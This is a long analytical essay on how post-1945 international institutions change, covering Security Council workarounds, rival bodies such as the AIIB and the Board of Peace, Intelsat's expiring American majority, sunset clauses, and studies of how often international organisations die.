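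The United States and Britain sought a Security Council resolution before invading Iraq in March 2003, but they withdrew their draft when France threatened a veto and it became doubtful that they had the nine votes needed to pass it. They then argued that Iraq's breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Most international lawyers rejected this argument, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the war illegal in 2004. In May 2003 the Council recognised the two countries as occupying powers and lifted most sanctions on Iraq, but it did not endorse the invasion.

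In both cases governments went to war without the Council's approval, then returned to it for help with the aftermath. They needed money, troops from other countries and a recognised legal basis for governing, which the Council could supply. Those needs gave the Council some influence over what came after, though it had been unable to prevent the wars.

Using force without the Security Council's approval is an option mainly for strong states. Any state can break the rule against using force, but the United States, Britain and France could also veto any penalty for doing so. Rivals can use such precedents too, as President Putin did in 2014 when he cited Kosovo to justify annexing Crimea.

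### Building parallel institutions

A parallel institution lets its founders write new rules instead of amending old ones. The table compares five such institutions with the bodies whose work they share.

| Body | Founded | Members | How it decides | Size beside the older body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | Signed June 2015, opened January 2016 | About 110, without the United States or Japan | Votes mostly follow capital. Major decisions need three-quarters of them. | $100 billion in capital; the World Bank's main lending arm has over $300 billion |
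| New Development Bank | Agreed July 2014, opened July 2015 | The five original BRICS and a few later members | Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and four of the five founders. | About $50 billion in subscribed capital |
| Chiang Mai arrangement | Bilateral credit lines 2000, common pool March 2010 | Ten South-East Asian states, China, Japan and South Korea | Loans need two-thirds of the votes. Basic changes need consensus. | $240 billion in pledges; the IMF can lend roughly $1 trillion |
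| G20 | Finance ministers 1999, leaders 2008 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus, with no founding treaty | No funds of its own |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Adopted July 2017, in force January 2021 | More than 70 states, none with nuclear weapons | Amendments need two-thirds of the parties. | The NPT has 190 or 191 |

China proposed the AIIB in 2013, while the US Congress was holding up the IMF's quota reform. China has about 26.5 per cent of the votes, just enough to block decisions that need 75 per cent, such as electing the bank's president, raising its capital and amending its articles. The United States has the same kind of block at the World Bank. Chinese officials said in 2015 that they had not sought a veto and that China's share would shrink as others joined, but it has stayed above a quarter. Founding members also each get 600 extra votes that later members don't,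 a small privilege that gave countries a reason to join early.

The AIIB has supplemented the World Bank, and the two banks jointly financed many of the AIIB's first projects. The AIIB may also have put pressure on Congress to approve the IMF reform. The Obama administration cited the new bank as a consequence of delaying the reform, and Congress approved the reform the same month the bank's articles took effect. But American officials also had other arguments, so the case gives only limited support to Lipscy's theory that outside options speed up reform.

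The five founders of the New Development Bank began with equal shares, so it takes two of them to block a decision. Although they had set up the bank partly in protest at the privileges of others, they jointly gave themselves a privilege of their own, a guarantee of at least 55 per cent of the votes however many states join.

The Chiang Mai arrangement grew out of the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when the United States and the IMF opposed a Japanese proposal for an Asian fund. China and Japan hold equal shares of about 28 per cent, so neither can block a loan alone. A member can borrow only 40 per cent of its limit without an IMF programme, and by 2025 no member had borrowed anything. When South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it turned to the US Federal Reserve. The arrangement may give its members some bargaining power, but it relies on the IMF to set conditions and has not replaced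 it.

The G20 displaced the smaller G7 as the main forum for economic crises in 2008, but it works through the IMF and has to follow the IMF's rules. The 2010 quota reform that its ministers agreed on could not take effect until the US Congress approved it. No G20 member has a formal veto, though each can withhold consensus.

Because the usual disarmament forum works by consensus, the states behind the nuclear ban treaty negotiated it under General Assembly rules, which required only a two-thirds vote. They adopted it by 122 votes to 1. The treaty bans nuclear weapons even for states that already have them, so a nuclear-armed state can join only by agreeing to get rid of its weapons, and none has done so. The treaty supplements the NPT for its parties, which must keep at least their existing safeguards. It also puts moral pressure on the nuclear-weapon states, but this has had no visible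 effect on their arsenals. Its founders gave themselves no privileges, which makes the rules fairer but gives the nuclear powers nothing in return for joining.

### The Board of Peace

The newest of these bodies, the Board of Peace, began with the Security Council's approval. On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803 by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution endorsed President Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza and welcomed the Board as a transitional administration there. It also authorised a stabilisation force, limited the mandate to Gaza, set it to expire at the end of 2027, and required a report every six months, according to NDTV's *All About Trump's 'Board Of Peace' That Brokered Hamas Disarmament Deal*.

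Trump signed the Board's charter at Davos on 22 January 2026, as RFE/RL's *Trump Signs 'Board Of Peace' Into Existence* describes. The charter does not mention Gaza and gives the Board the task of securing peace "in areas affected or threatened by conflict" anywhere. Moitra (2026), in *The Charter of the Board of Peace*, points out that this is much broader than what the Council authorised. The full text, which Magid, in *Full text*, published for The Times of Israel, names Donald J. Trump as chairman and gives him these powers:

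- He alone invites states to join and renews their three-year terms. He can also remove a member unless two-thirds of the members object.
- Each member has one vote, but majority decisions need his approval. He can also issue resolutions himself on the Board's behalf.
- He chooses and can dismiss the Executive Board, which runs daily business, and he can veto its decisions at any time.
- Any amendment needs his confirmation, and changes to the chapters on membership, governance and money also need unanimity.
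- He picks his successor and leaves office only by resigning or if the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapacitated.
- He has the last word on what the charter means.

The UN Charter gives its main privileges to states, whereas the Board of Peace's charter gives them to a person. Trump separately represents the United States on the Board, and no provision ends his chairmanship when his presidency ends. His powers also go further than a permanent member's veto, which can stop the Security Council from acting but cannot make it act.

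States can also buy an exemption from the three-year limit by paying more than $1 billion in cash within a year of the charter taking effect. The White House correctly says there is no minimum fee to join, since the payment buys only a longer stay. The chairman can remove a paying member in the same way as any other, so the seat is less secure than reports of a "permanent" one suggest.

The Board of Peace lists 28 members on its website, including the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Turkey, Pakistan and Indonesia. The United States is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France, Britain and Germany refused to join, and the Palestinians have no representative. The journalist Ayesha Naz puts the number of invitations at 62 in JURIST's *A Veto You Can’t See* (2026).

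Naz argues that the Council gave its authority to a body it cannot oversee, and that this hides decisions from view more effectively than a veto. She is right that the chairman answers to nobody under the Board's charter, but the Council has more control than she suggests. The Board must report to the Council, and its mandate will lapse after 31 December 2027 unless the Council renews it, which Russia or China could veto. Until that date, the United States could veto any attempt to end the mandate. Outside Gaza, the Board has no authority from the Council. The Better World Campaign, a group that promotes American support for the UN, notes that Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Board's charter, by contrast, says no member has to take part in a mission without its consent.

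Governments disagree about what the Board is for. Deccan Herald's *Trump Board of Peace plan gives sweeping powers to one man* reports that in January Trump said it "might" replace the UN, and that the Cambridge lawyer Marc Weller called it a direct assault on the organisation. A week later Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators that it was not a replacement and that its sole focus "right now" was Gaza, according to *US seeks to quell fears that Trump's 'Board of Peace' will replace* (Del Valle, 2026). In June Rubio announced that it would become an international non-governmental organisation. Naz thinks this would shield Gulf states' $7 billion in pledges from Senate scrutiny. She also reports that the United States had not yet transferred any of the $10 billion it pledged.

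The Board has achieved little of its plan for Gaza. Its officials envisioned a force of 20,000, but by July Israel had approved 200 troops. At the end of July, Trump announced a deal to disarm Hamas, but *Trump, Board of Peace officials meet on Gaza plan, says source* (Holland and Bogage, 2026) reports that Hamas was still refusing to disarm on 30 November. It also reports that foreign troops could enter Gaza as soon as January 2027. Indonesia, which had promised some of the troops, said in October that its discussions with the Board remained on hold (The Jakarta Post, *UN expert urges Indonesia to reconsider involvement in Trump's Gaza board*, 2026). A November editorial, *Time to exit Trump's BoP* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), urged Indonesia to leave the Board, which the charter allows at any time.

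The Board also dissolves at the end of each odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November. The first deadline is in 2027, about six weeks before the UN mandate runs out.

### Four types of gradual change

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in a 2010 book on institutional change, distinguished four ways in which institutions change gradually.

| Type | What happens | Examples from the post-1945 settlement |
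|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones. | None in full; the G20's takeover of the G7's role in economic crises comes closest. |
| Layering | New rules sit on top of old ones or beside them. | Uniting for Peace, Resolution 76/262, the parallel banks, the ban treaty, the Board of Peace |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but changes in the world alter their effect. | IMF votes that have fallen behind China's share of world output |
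| Conversion | People put existing rules to a new use. | Peacekeeping, and the IMF's move from exchange rates to crisis lending |

These categories overlap. Uniting for Peace is also partly conversion, because it reinterpreted the word "primary", and the Board of Peace would become displacement if it took over the Council's work, as Trump suggested it might. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India is layering, because it added an exception without changing the NPT's cutoff date.

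Mahoney and Thelen also predict which type of change to expect. When defenders of the old rules can easily veto change, they expect layering if the rules are tightly written and drift if the rules leave a lot of room for interpretation. When vetoes are weak, they expect displacement or conversion. The Charter's veto is very strong, and layering is the most common type. Peacekeeping looks like an exception, because it is conversion despite a strong veto. This is probably because the veto can block Charter amendments and Council decisions, but not the Assembly's or the Secretary-General's interpretations of the Charter.

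The wars over Kosovo and Iraq do not fit any of the four types, because the governments involved broke or stretched a rule without replacing it. This would become drift if other states stopped expecting the Council to authorise force. In 2003 that expectation was still strong enough that the United States and Britain sought a resolution, and invented a legal argument when they could not get one.

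### How far did influence move?

Influence has shifted most in development finance. A government in Asia can now borrow from a bank in which China can block major decisions and the United States has no vote. Influence has shifted less in crisis lending, where governments still turn to the IMF and none has borrowed from the Chiang Mai pool.

The five permanent members of the Security Council can still block any binding UN decision on security. Their critics have gained a forum where they can embarrass the permanent members and occasionally do more, as when they sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt and suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council. But the permanent members have made the most effective use of workarounds, in Kosovo and Iraq, so bypassing the Council has often increased their advantage over other states.

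The results also depend on who builds the alternative. Liechtenstein and the supporters of the nuclear ban treaty wrote rules that treat every state alike, but the states they most wanted to restrain have changed little. China and Trump each built a body whose leading founder can block decisions, including amendments. The AIIB has lent on a large scale, but the Board of Peace has not, so giving the founder this power doesn't guarantee results either.

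## Can founding privileges be made to expire?

The founders of the UN and the IMF put no end date on their privileges, and members of the NPT used its one time limit to make the treaty permanent. Other founders set limits. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began in 1964 with an American majority that members had promised to renegotiate. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, expired after fifty years.

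### Intelsat's interim majority

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in 1961. The following year Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build it with other countries, and the president appointed three of its directors. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement under which Comsat held the American share and managed the system.

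Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) puts the American quota at 60.1 per cent. The annex to the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0, and its nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. Forethought's paper also claims that the American quota could never fall below 50.5 per cent, which fits 61.0 but not 60.1. Newcomers together could take at most 17 per cent, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion, so the United States would keep at least 83 per cent of its original quota. That is 50.6 per cent if it started with 61.0, but only 49.9 if it started with 60.1.

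The United States could therefore carry ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so at first the United States needed some European support for these. After sixty days, the requirement for the most urgent of them fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could not block those indefinitely.

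The agreement also set a timetable for replacing itself. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. Members were to aim for a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. But under Article XV the interim rules continued until the new ones took effect, with no final date, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed.

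The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington the following February. INTELSAT's *List of Documents* (1969) includes the report among the conference's papers. Negotiators took two more years to agree on a text, which came into force in February 1973, three years behind the target and in the last month its terms allowed.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
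|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 per cent at the start, with a floor of about 50.6 | At most 40 per cent on the Board of Governors |
| How shares change | Quotas shrink as new members join. | Shares follow each member's use of the satellites. |
| Important decisions | The American votes plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors |
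| Management | Comsat | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |

The 40 per cent cap in the INTELSAT (1971) agreement applied to votes, not ownership. If the United States had accounted for 55 per cent of use, it would have owned 55 per cent of the system but cast only 40 per cent of the votes, and the other governors would have divided the other 15 percentage points of the vote equally. The United States could still defeat a two-thirds vote by itself, but it needed three other governors to join it to block a decision that all the rest supported.

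No member could block an amendment alone. An amendment usually needed the support of two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the shares, but 85 per cent of the states could also pass one regardless of their shares. The IMF's 85 per cent rule is based on votes rather than the number of states.

### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

The new agreement could not take effect without American consent, because it needed ratification by members holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States could have refused and kept its majority.

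Forethought explains that the United States promised to renegotiate in order to get good terms quickly. It was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted an early success. The telephone company AT&T was also planning its own system, which would mainly have served rich countries, and new transatlantic cables were due by 1966. Both the American negotiators and the Europeans expected the American technological lead to shrink. The Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible and accepted that the permanent terms would be worse for them.

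The decisions that mattered most to Washington also came early. It wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, where each stays above the same point on Earth, because these needed simpler ground stations and could reach developing countries. Intelsat chose them and had worldwide coverage by 1969, so a majority was worth less by the time the renegotiation began that year.

The United States also needed willing partners. Other governments controlled the sites for ground stations, and an international body, in which each state had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies. Imposing a system would have defeated its purpose of winning over developing countries during the Cold War. The treaty texts confirm what the United States gave up, but the explanation of its motives rests largely on Forethought's reading of the historical literature.

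The United States did not get everything it wanted in 1971. It hoped to prevent regional satellite systems, but the new agreement required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international system, and Intelsat could only make recommendations. The earlier interim agreement stated the aim of building a single global system but had no article banning regional ones, although Forethought writes that it disallowed them.

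Intelsat then faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which opened in 1988. It had to cut its prices in rich countries, and because it had to charge everyone the same rates, it lost income in poor countries too. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to support it. Congress passed a law in 2000 (Forethought's timeline has 2001) that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised, and Intelsat privatised in July 2001. The United States had given up its majority in 1973, but it could still press the other members to end Intelsat as an intergovernmental business because it controlled a market that Intelsat needed.

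### The Coal and Steel Community's fifty years

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community in Paris in April 1951. It put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority, partly to make another war between France and Germany impossible. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952, and Article 97 limited it to fifty years.

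The largest producers had a privilege in the Council of national ministers. When the Council had to approve a proposal from the High Authority, the majority normally had to include a state that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. At first only France and West Germany produced that much. Later treaties lowered the threshold as new members joined.

The same six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957, this time without an expiry date. A single Commission took over the work of the High Authority in 1967. By the 1990s coal and steel were a much smaller part of Europe's economy, and governments decided to let the old treaty lapse, which it did on 23 July 2002. The European Community's general rules covered both industries from the next day. The money left over went into a fund for coal and steel research.

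The clause took effect on schedule, but it is weak evidence that an end date can remove a privilege from states that still want it. France and Germany had long since moved their influence into the European Community, where large states had extra votes, so they lost almost nothing when they gave up their position in the older body.

### Why states choose limited terms

Most international agreements are less permanent than the UN Charter. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the UN, dating from 1925 to 2004, and found that the typical one has a limited term. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones. Only 13 of the 234 have no time limit, no exit clause and no provision for suspending obligations in an emergency.

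Koremenos argues that states limit the length of agreements because they are uncertain how the benefits will be divided. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to two states, and one of them gets 4. After five years, a change in the market might raise its share to 8 or cut it to 0, with equal probability. Its average is still 4, but under a permanent agreement it has an even chance of getting nothing from then on. If the states renegotiate every five years, each can expect close to its original share, minus the cost of bargaining. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) derived three predictions from a formal version of this argument: limited terms are more likely when uncertainty is greater, when states dislike risk more, and when renegotiation costs less. She reports that the evidence supports them.

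An earlier model, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, adds noise, meaning that results vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to the agreement. When there is noise, a state can learn little from a bad year about whether the terms are bad, so it has less to gain from reopening them.

The best example of time-limited founding privileges in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota that also set its share of the votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix the shares while they dominated the market, but African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted to be able to change them. The agreement's time limit made a deeper commitment possible. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without it. She also thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent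 agreement, because Washington was suspending its free-market principles for Cold War reasons. Members redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

This is good evidence that expiry can help governments agree, but the sample is a poor guide to bodies like the Security Council. It includes many agreements between two states, and the average agreement creates no international organisation. Members of a large organisation have more to lose if it expires, and they need more governments to agree before they can renew it. The IMF's Articles have no end date, although exchange rates and trade are at least as uncertain as coffee prices.

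### Who gains when the rules reopen?

Expiry lets rules change as power shifts, so it benefits the party that will be stronger when the date arrives. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues similarly that a state that expects to gain power loses an opportunity if it accepts rules that are hard to leave. In 1964 the Europeans expected to catch up with the United States, so they wanted a renegotiation and the Americans wanted to postpone it.

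If the leading state instead expects to pull further ahead, weaker states should want to fix the terms early, and the leader may gain more from reopening them. Forethought, which considers Intelsat as a model for an AGI project, notes that a country whose lead is growing may be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

A state in relative decline can also do well if other states need its consent, as the United States did when it kept its IMF veto in the 1970s.

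In 2017 the United States proposed that the North American trade agreement expire every five years unless all three members renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected that companies would not build factories if tariffs might return so soon. The three settled on a term of sixteen years, with a joint review after six. In this case the strongest member wanted a short term, while the weaker ones relied on the agreement lasting.

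An end date can also weaken cooperation before it arrives. If two states know that an agreement will end next year, neither has much reason to protect the other's goodwill by behaving well. The problem is smaller when both expect a renewal, but then they are relying on something the text does not guarantee. The coffee agreements show this risk. Koremenos is too generous in treating their end as a success on the grounds that prices had recovered and Latin American economies had diversified. The quota system broke down in July 1989 when members could not agree on new terms, and prices fell sharply, which hurt growers who had planted on the assumption that it would continue.

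States can also revise an agreement by renegotiating it rather than letting it expire. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that governments reopen investment treaties when they learn more about the legal and political consequences of their commitments. Renegotiation is much easier between two states than among the 193 members of the United Nations.

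### How the devices work and fail

| Device | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rules lapse on a set date unless members renew them. | Members can remove the date, or the holders can move their influence to a permanent body first. |
| Scheduled review | Members must reconsider the rules by a set date. | The old rules continue if members disagree or never meet, as with the UN Charter conference that governments never held after 1955. |
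| Automatic share adjustment | A formula resets votes as use, output or payments change. | Whoever chooses the measure largely decides the result. |
| Time-limited seats | Each holder's term ends, and it must win the seat again or step down. | The same states can return every time. |
| Exit rights | A member can leave after giving notice. | The threat is empty if a member has nowhere else to go. |

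Intelsat used several of these methods together. Its scheduled review succeeded, though only with American consent. Members' shares then followed their use of the system, which is easier to measure than economic weight. The IMF's formula changes nothing until members vote for new quotas. Intelsat's members could also leave on three months' notice, but this gave the Europeans little leverage in 1964 because they had no satellites or launchers of their own.

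Time-limited seats have a mixed record. Elected members of the Security Council rotate because they cannot be re-elected immediately. The IAEA's board decides each year which states hold the seats reserved for those most advanced in nuclear technology, yet the United States, Russia, Britain and France have always kept theirs.

The rule for what happens when members cannot agree matters more than the expiry date. If the old rules continue, as under Intelsat's interim agreement, the privileged member gains from delay. If the whole institution ends, the members who depend on it most have the least bargaining power, and they may renew the privilege to save the rest. Non-nuclear states were in that position over the NPT in 1995. The Board of Peace's charter is worse, because it lets the chairman alone decide whether to renew the Board.

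Comsat's contract avoided both problems. The 1971 agreement ended Comsat's management of the satellites six years after the agreement took effect, whether or not members had settled anything else. Intelsat carried on without Comsat as manager, so nobody had to threaten the institution to end the privilege. A founding charter could likewise set a date on which a veto or permanent seat lapses while the other rules stay in force. The holder would have to agree to this at the start and have no power to amend the date away later.

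## How long do international institutions usually last, and what goes with survival?

A founding charter needs an end date for its privileges only if the institution is likely to outlive the conditions that produced them. The UN and the IMF are biased evidence that it will, because writers on the post-1945 settlement cite them for having survived. Hardly anyone cites as precedents the International Refugee Organization or the planned International Trade Organization, which date from the same decade. Members dissolved the first in 1952, and governments abandoned the charter of the second after President Truman stopped asking Congress to approve it.

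### Counting the dead

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, and left out bodies created by other organisations, such as UNICEF.

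| How the organisation ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it. | 61 | The League of Nations |
| Its members dissolved it. | 58 | The Warsaw Pact, in 1991 |
| It showed no activity for ten years. | 48 | The Conference of Independent African States |
| It merged into another body. | 40 | Two European space organisations that became the European Space Agency in 1975 |
| Its treaty expired. | 4 | The European Coal and Steel Community, in 2002 |

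(The categories add up to 211, seven short of her total.) Nearly half of the organisations that ended merged with another or handed over to a successor. Only about 110, or one in five of the whole sample, ended in some other way.

The average age at death was 23 years, but that figure excludes organisations still operating, so it isn't a life expectancy. Of the 24 founded before 1900, eleven were still working in 2015.

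*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) gives a second count, which doesn't treat mergers or replacements as deaths. It finds that 136 of 532 organisations died, about a quarter, and that the risk in any one year was 0.7 per cent. If that risk were the same for every organisation at every age, 57 per cent of them would still exist after eighty years. The UN's survival since 1945 is therefore not remarkable in itself. It is even less remarkable for a large body, because *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, although 21 major organisations have died since 1815.

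### What goes with survival?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that, over the two centuries, European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and African and American ones about six times as likely. Organisations with more members also lasted longer. She suggests that a global body can still be useful to some of its members when a crisis hits the others. But the causation may run the other way, since states join organisations that are doing well.

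Risk also varied with the kind of work an organisation did. Technical, scientific and general-purpose organisations had the lowest risk. Security organisations had the highest, though this result is statistically significant only if successions don't count as deaths. Her closer look at the First World War shows the same pattern. Of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 31 survived the war, and the survivors had on average twice as many members as the others. Those that lasted longest mostly did useful, unglamorous work, like the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

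International organisations have died more often during periods of political upheaval. A quarter of existing organisations died in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The share was 5 per cent in the 1980s, then rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a follow-up study, also identifies external shocks as a leading cause of death.

Survival rates fall quickly during an organisation's first thirty years and level off at around fifty years. This may mean that organisations grow sturdier with age, as members invest in them and get used to their rules. But the same curve would appear if age had no effect and the badly founded organisations died first.

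Global organizations with broad mandates that survived their first fifty years were likely to keep going whatever their voting rules, so the UN's age is weak evidence that the veto preserved it. The League of Nations also had a broad mandate and members on every continent, but it lasted 26 years.

These figures weaken strong claims about lock-in. States have replaced an international organisation with a successor at least 61 times, which would be unlikely if replacement were as difficult as some theories of path dependence imply. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that international organisations are less durable than those theories suggest but more durable than sceptics believe. She also suggests, but has not tested, that states create a successor when a few members are blocking reform of the original. Governments replacing the League with the UN could be one example, but that took a world war,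 and most of the other successions involved far less powerful bodies.

### Organisations that exist without functioning

An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. She compared members' actual trade with the prediction of a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language. She then sorted the organisations year by year:

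- An organisation was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded as much as the model predicted, or more.
- It was a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted.
- It was dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive.

About 52 per cent of the organisations were classed as alive, 38 per cent as zombies and 10 per cent as dead. An organisation could move between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, for example, went eighteen years without a full meeting and then held one in 2012.

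Gray found that organisations were more often alive if their secretariats could act independently and attract good staff. She measured how attractive a secretariat was to staff by the hardship allowance the US State Department pays in its city, which is zero in Brussels, 25 per cent in Jakarta and 50 per cent in Freetown. This is a rough proxy because high allowances are often paid in poor or violent regions, where cooperation would be difficult anyway. Her main models control for the total size of members' economies but not for their poverty. The trade test is also rough, since trade can fall short for reasons that no secretariat could fix.

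Gray's percentages can't be applied to the UN or the IMF, which have no single output to measure. The UN does have idle parts, such as the Trusteeship Council, which suspended work in 1994 after the last territory it supervised became independent. The Council is still in the Charter because deleting it would take an amendment. In a later policy brief, Gray lists "change" as a separate condition alongside life, stagnation and decline, and the IMF after 1973 seems to fit that category.

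### Does it matter who leaves?

The League lost many of its members before it closed, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a withdrawal preceded only 7 per cent of international organisations' deaths, and that only 13 per cent of withdrawals came before a death. Losing several members at once didn't reliably raise the risk of death either. The IMF lost Poland in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965, and only Cuba has not rejoined.

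Withdrawal is also less common and less final than the news suggests. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, with no upward trend. They report that about half of the states that left later returned, though they gave a figure of 40 per cent in their 2024 paper. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from other members' and when they are losing power, because their bargaining position will worsen.

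Withdrawals by founding members are the exception. After a founder announced its withdrawal, the organisation's risk of dying the next year was about five times higher, although the uncertainty ranges from 1.4 times to nearly 20. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing, as they did with the Warsaw Pact.

The exit of an economically powerful state, by contrast, went with longer survival. This result needs caution because only five of the 51 organisations that such states left later died, and the estimated effect is so extreme that it probably reflects little more than the fact that none died in the year after the exit. Still, the United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six.

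If founders' exits are dangerous, founding privileges may help an institution survive by giving founders a reason to stay. American policy is consistent with this. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but the list did not include the UN, where it has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the most votes. The data on withdrawals don't record which members held privileges, so they can't show whether privileges generally keep founders from leaving.

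### Ikenberry's bargain

Most of the organisations in these samples are small, and few of them came out of a peace settlement. The best-known theory of those that did is G. John Ikenberry's, in his book *After Victory* (2001). Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, starts from the fact that a great war can leave one state far ahead of the rest. That state can dominate the others, go home, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order. He argues that the last option can be the best for it, through a bargain:

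1. The leading state expects its lead to shrink.
2. It joins institutions that limit how it can use its power and give weaker states a say.
3. The weaker states, which fear being either dominated or abandoned, agree to keep to the rules.
4. The rules become costly to replace, so they go on favouring the leading state after its lead has shrunk.

Suppose the leading state could gain 10 a year for twenty years by using its power freely, then 3 a year for the next twenty, when others have caught up. Under agreed rules it would gain 8 a year and then 6, for a total of 280 over forty years instead of 260. It comes out ahead only if the other states still keep to the rules in the second period, and its government has reason to sign only if it cares about gains that come long after it has left office.

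Ikenberry expects a fuller bargain when the leading state is further ahead, since it then has more to offer. He also expects a fuller bargain when the states are democracies. Outsiders can see how a democracy makes decisions and can lobby it, so its promises are easier to believe.

| Settlement | Leading state | What it offered | Result, on Ikenberry's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Britain, ahead in money and at sea but not on land | It returned captured colonies and joined regular consultations. | Some restraint but weak commitments, since most of its partners were autocracies |
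| 1919 | The United States, rich but not in command of the peace | Membership of a League that would protect every member's territory | Failure, as the allies disagreed and the Senate refused to join |
| 1945 | The United States, with perhaps half of world output | The Bretton Woods bodies, NATO and constant consultation with allies | The fullest bargain, made among industrial democracies |

His main evidence that the last bargain worked is that NATO and the Western economic institutions outlived the Soviet threat.

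### The realist reply

Realists, who think states' relative power explains most of world politics, expect rules to last only as long as the power behind them. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin described a cycle in which the winner of a great war writes the rules, other states grow stronger, and the mismatch between rules and power eventually leads to another war. John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own.

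Realist critics of Ikenberry's *After Victory*, including Randall Schweller, doubted that institutions can restrain a state much stronger than its partners. This is a serious problem for Ikenberry, because he argues that the bargain between strong and weak states is fullest when the leader's advantage is largest, which is also when nobody can make the leader keep its word. He answers that democracy compensates for this, since an open government cannot easily break its promises unnoticed, but other states can notice a broken promise and still be unable to do anything about it.

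The two theories are harder to tell apart than they look because some realists accept that rules may outlast a shift in power for a while, since renegotiating them is difficult. Both sides then expect old rules to linger but disagree about how long.

### Checking both against the cases

The Concert of Europe was the great powers' practice of consulting one another after the Napoleonic Wars. In November 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their wartime alliance and agreed to meet at fixed periods, and France joined them in 1818. They held four congresses by 1822. Britain objected to the others' wish to put down revolutions abroad, and it stopped taking part after the fourth congress, at Verona, backed a French invasion of Spain. The powers still met during crises. They settled Belgium's independence in the 1830s and redrew borders in the Balkans in 1878. Between those settlements,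 Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War, and all five powers were at war in 1914.

The Concert of Europe lasted seven, 39 or 99 years, depending on whether it ended with the congresses, the Crimean War or the First World War. It had no secretariat, so it falls outside Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's definition of an international organization. The same peacemakers set up a commission for shipping on the Rhine, which meets the definition and still exists. After 1918 the victors moved its headquarters from Mannheim in Germany to Strasbourg in France and brought in Britain, Italy and Belgium.

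The idea that rules last as long as the leading state's power fits this case poorly, because Britain's industrial and naval lead was still growing when the congresses stopped. Ikenberry can explain this by pointing to the autocracies. Realists can answer that the order depended on a balance among five powers, which held until Germany united in 1871. That fits the dates better, but it is no longer a theory about a leading state.

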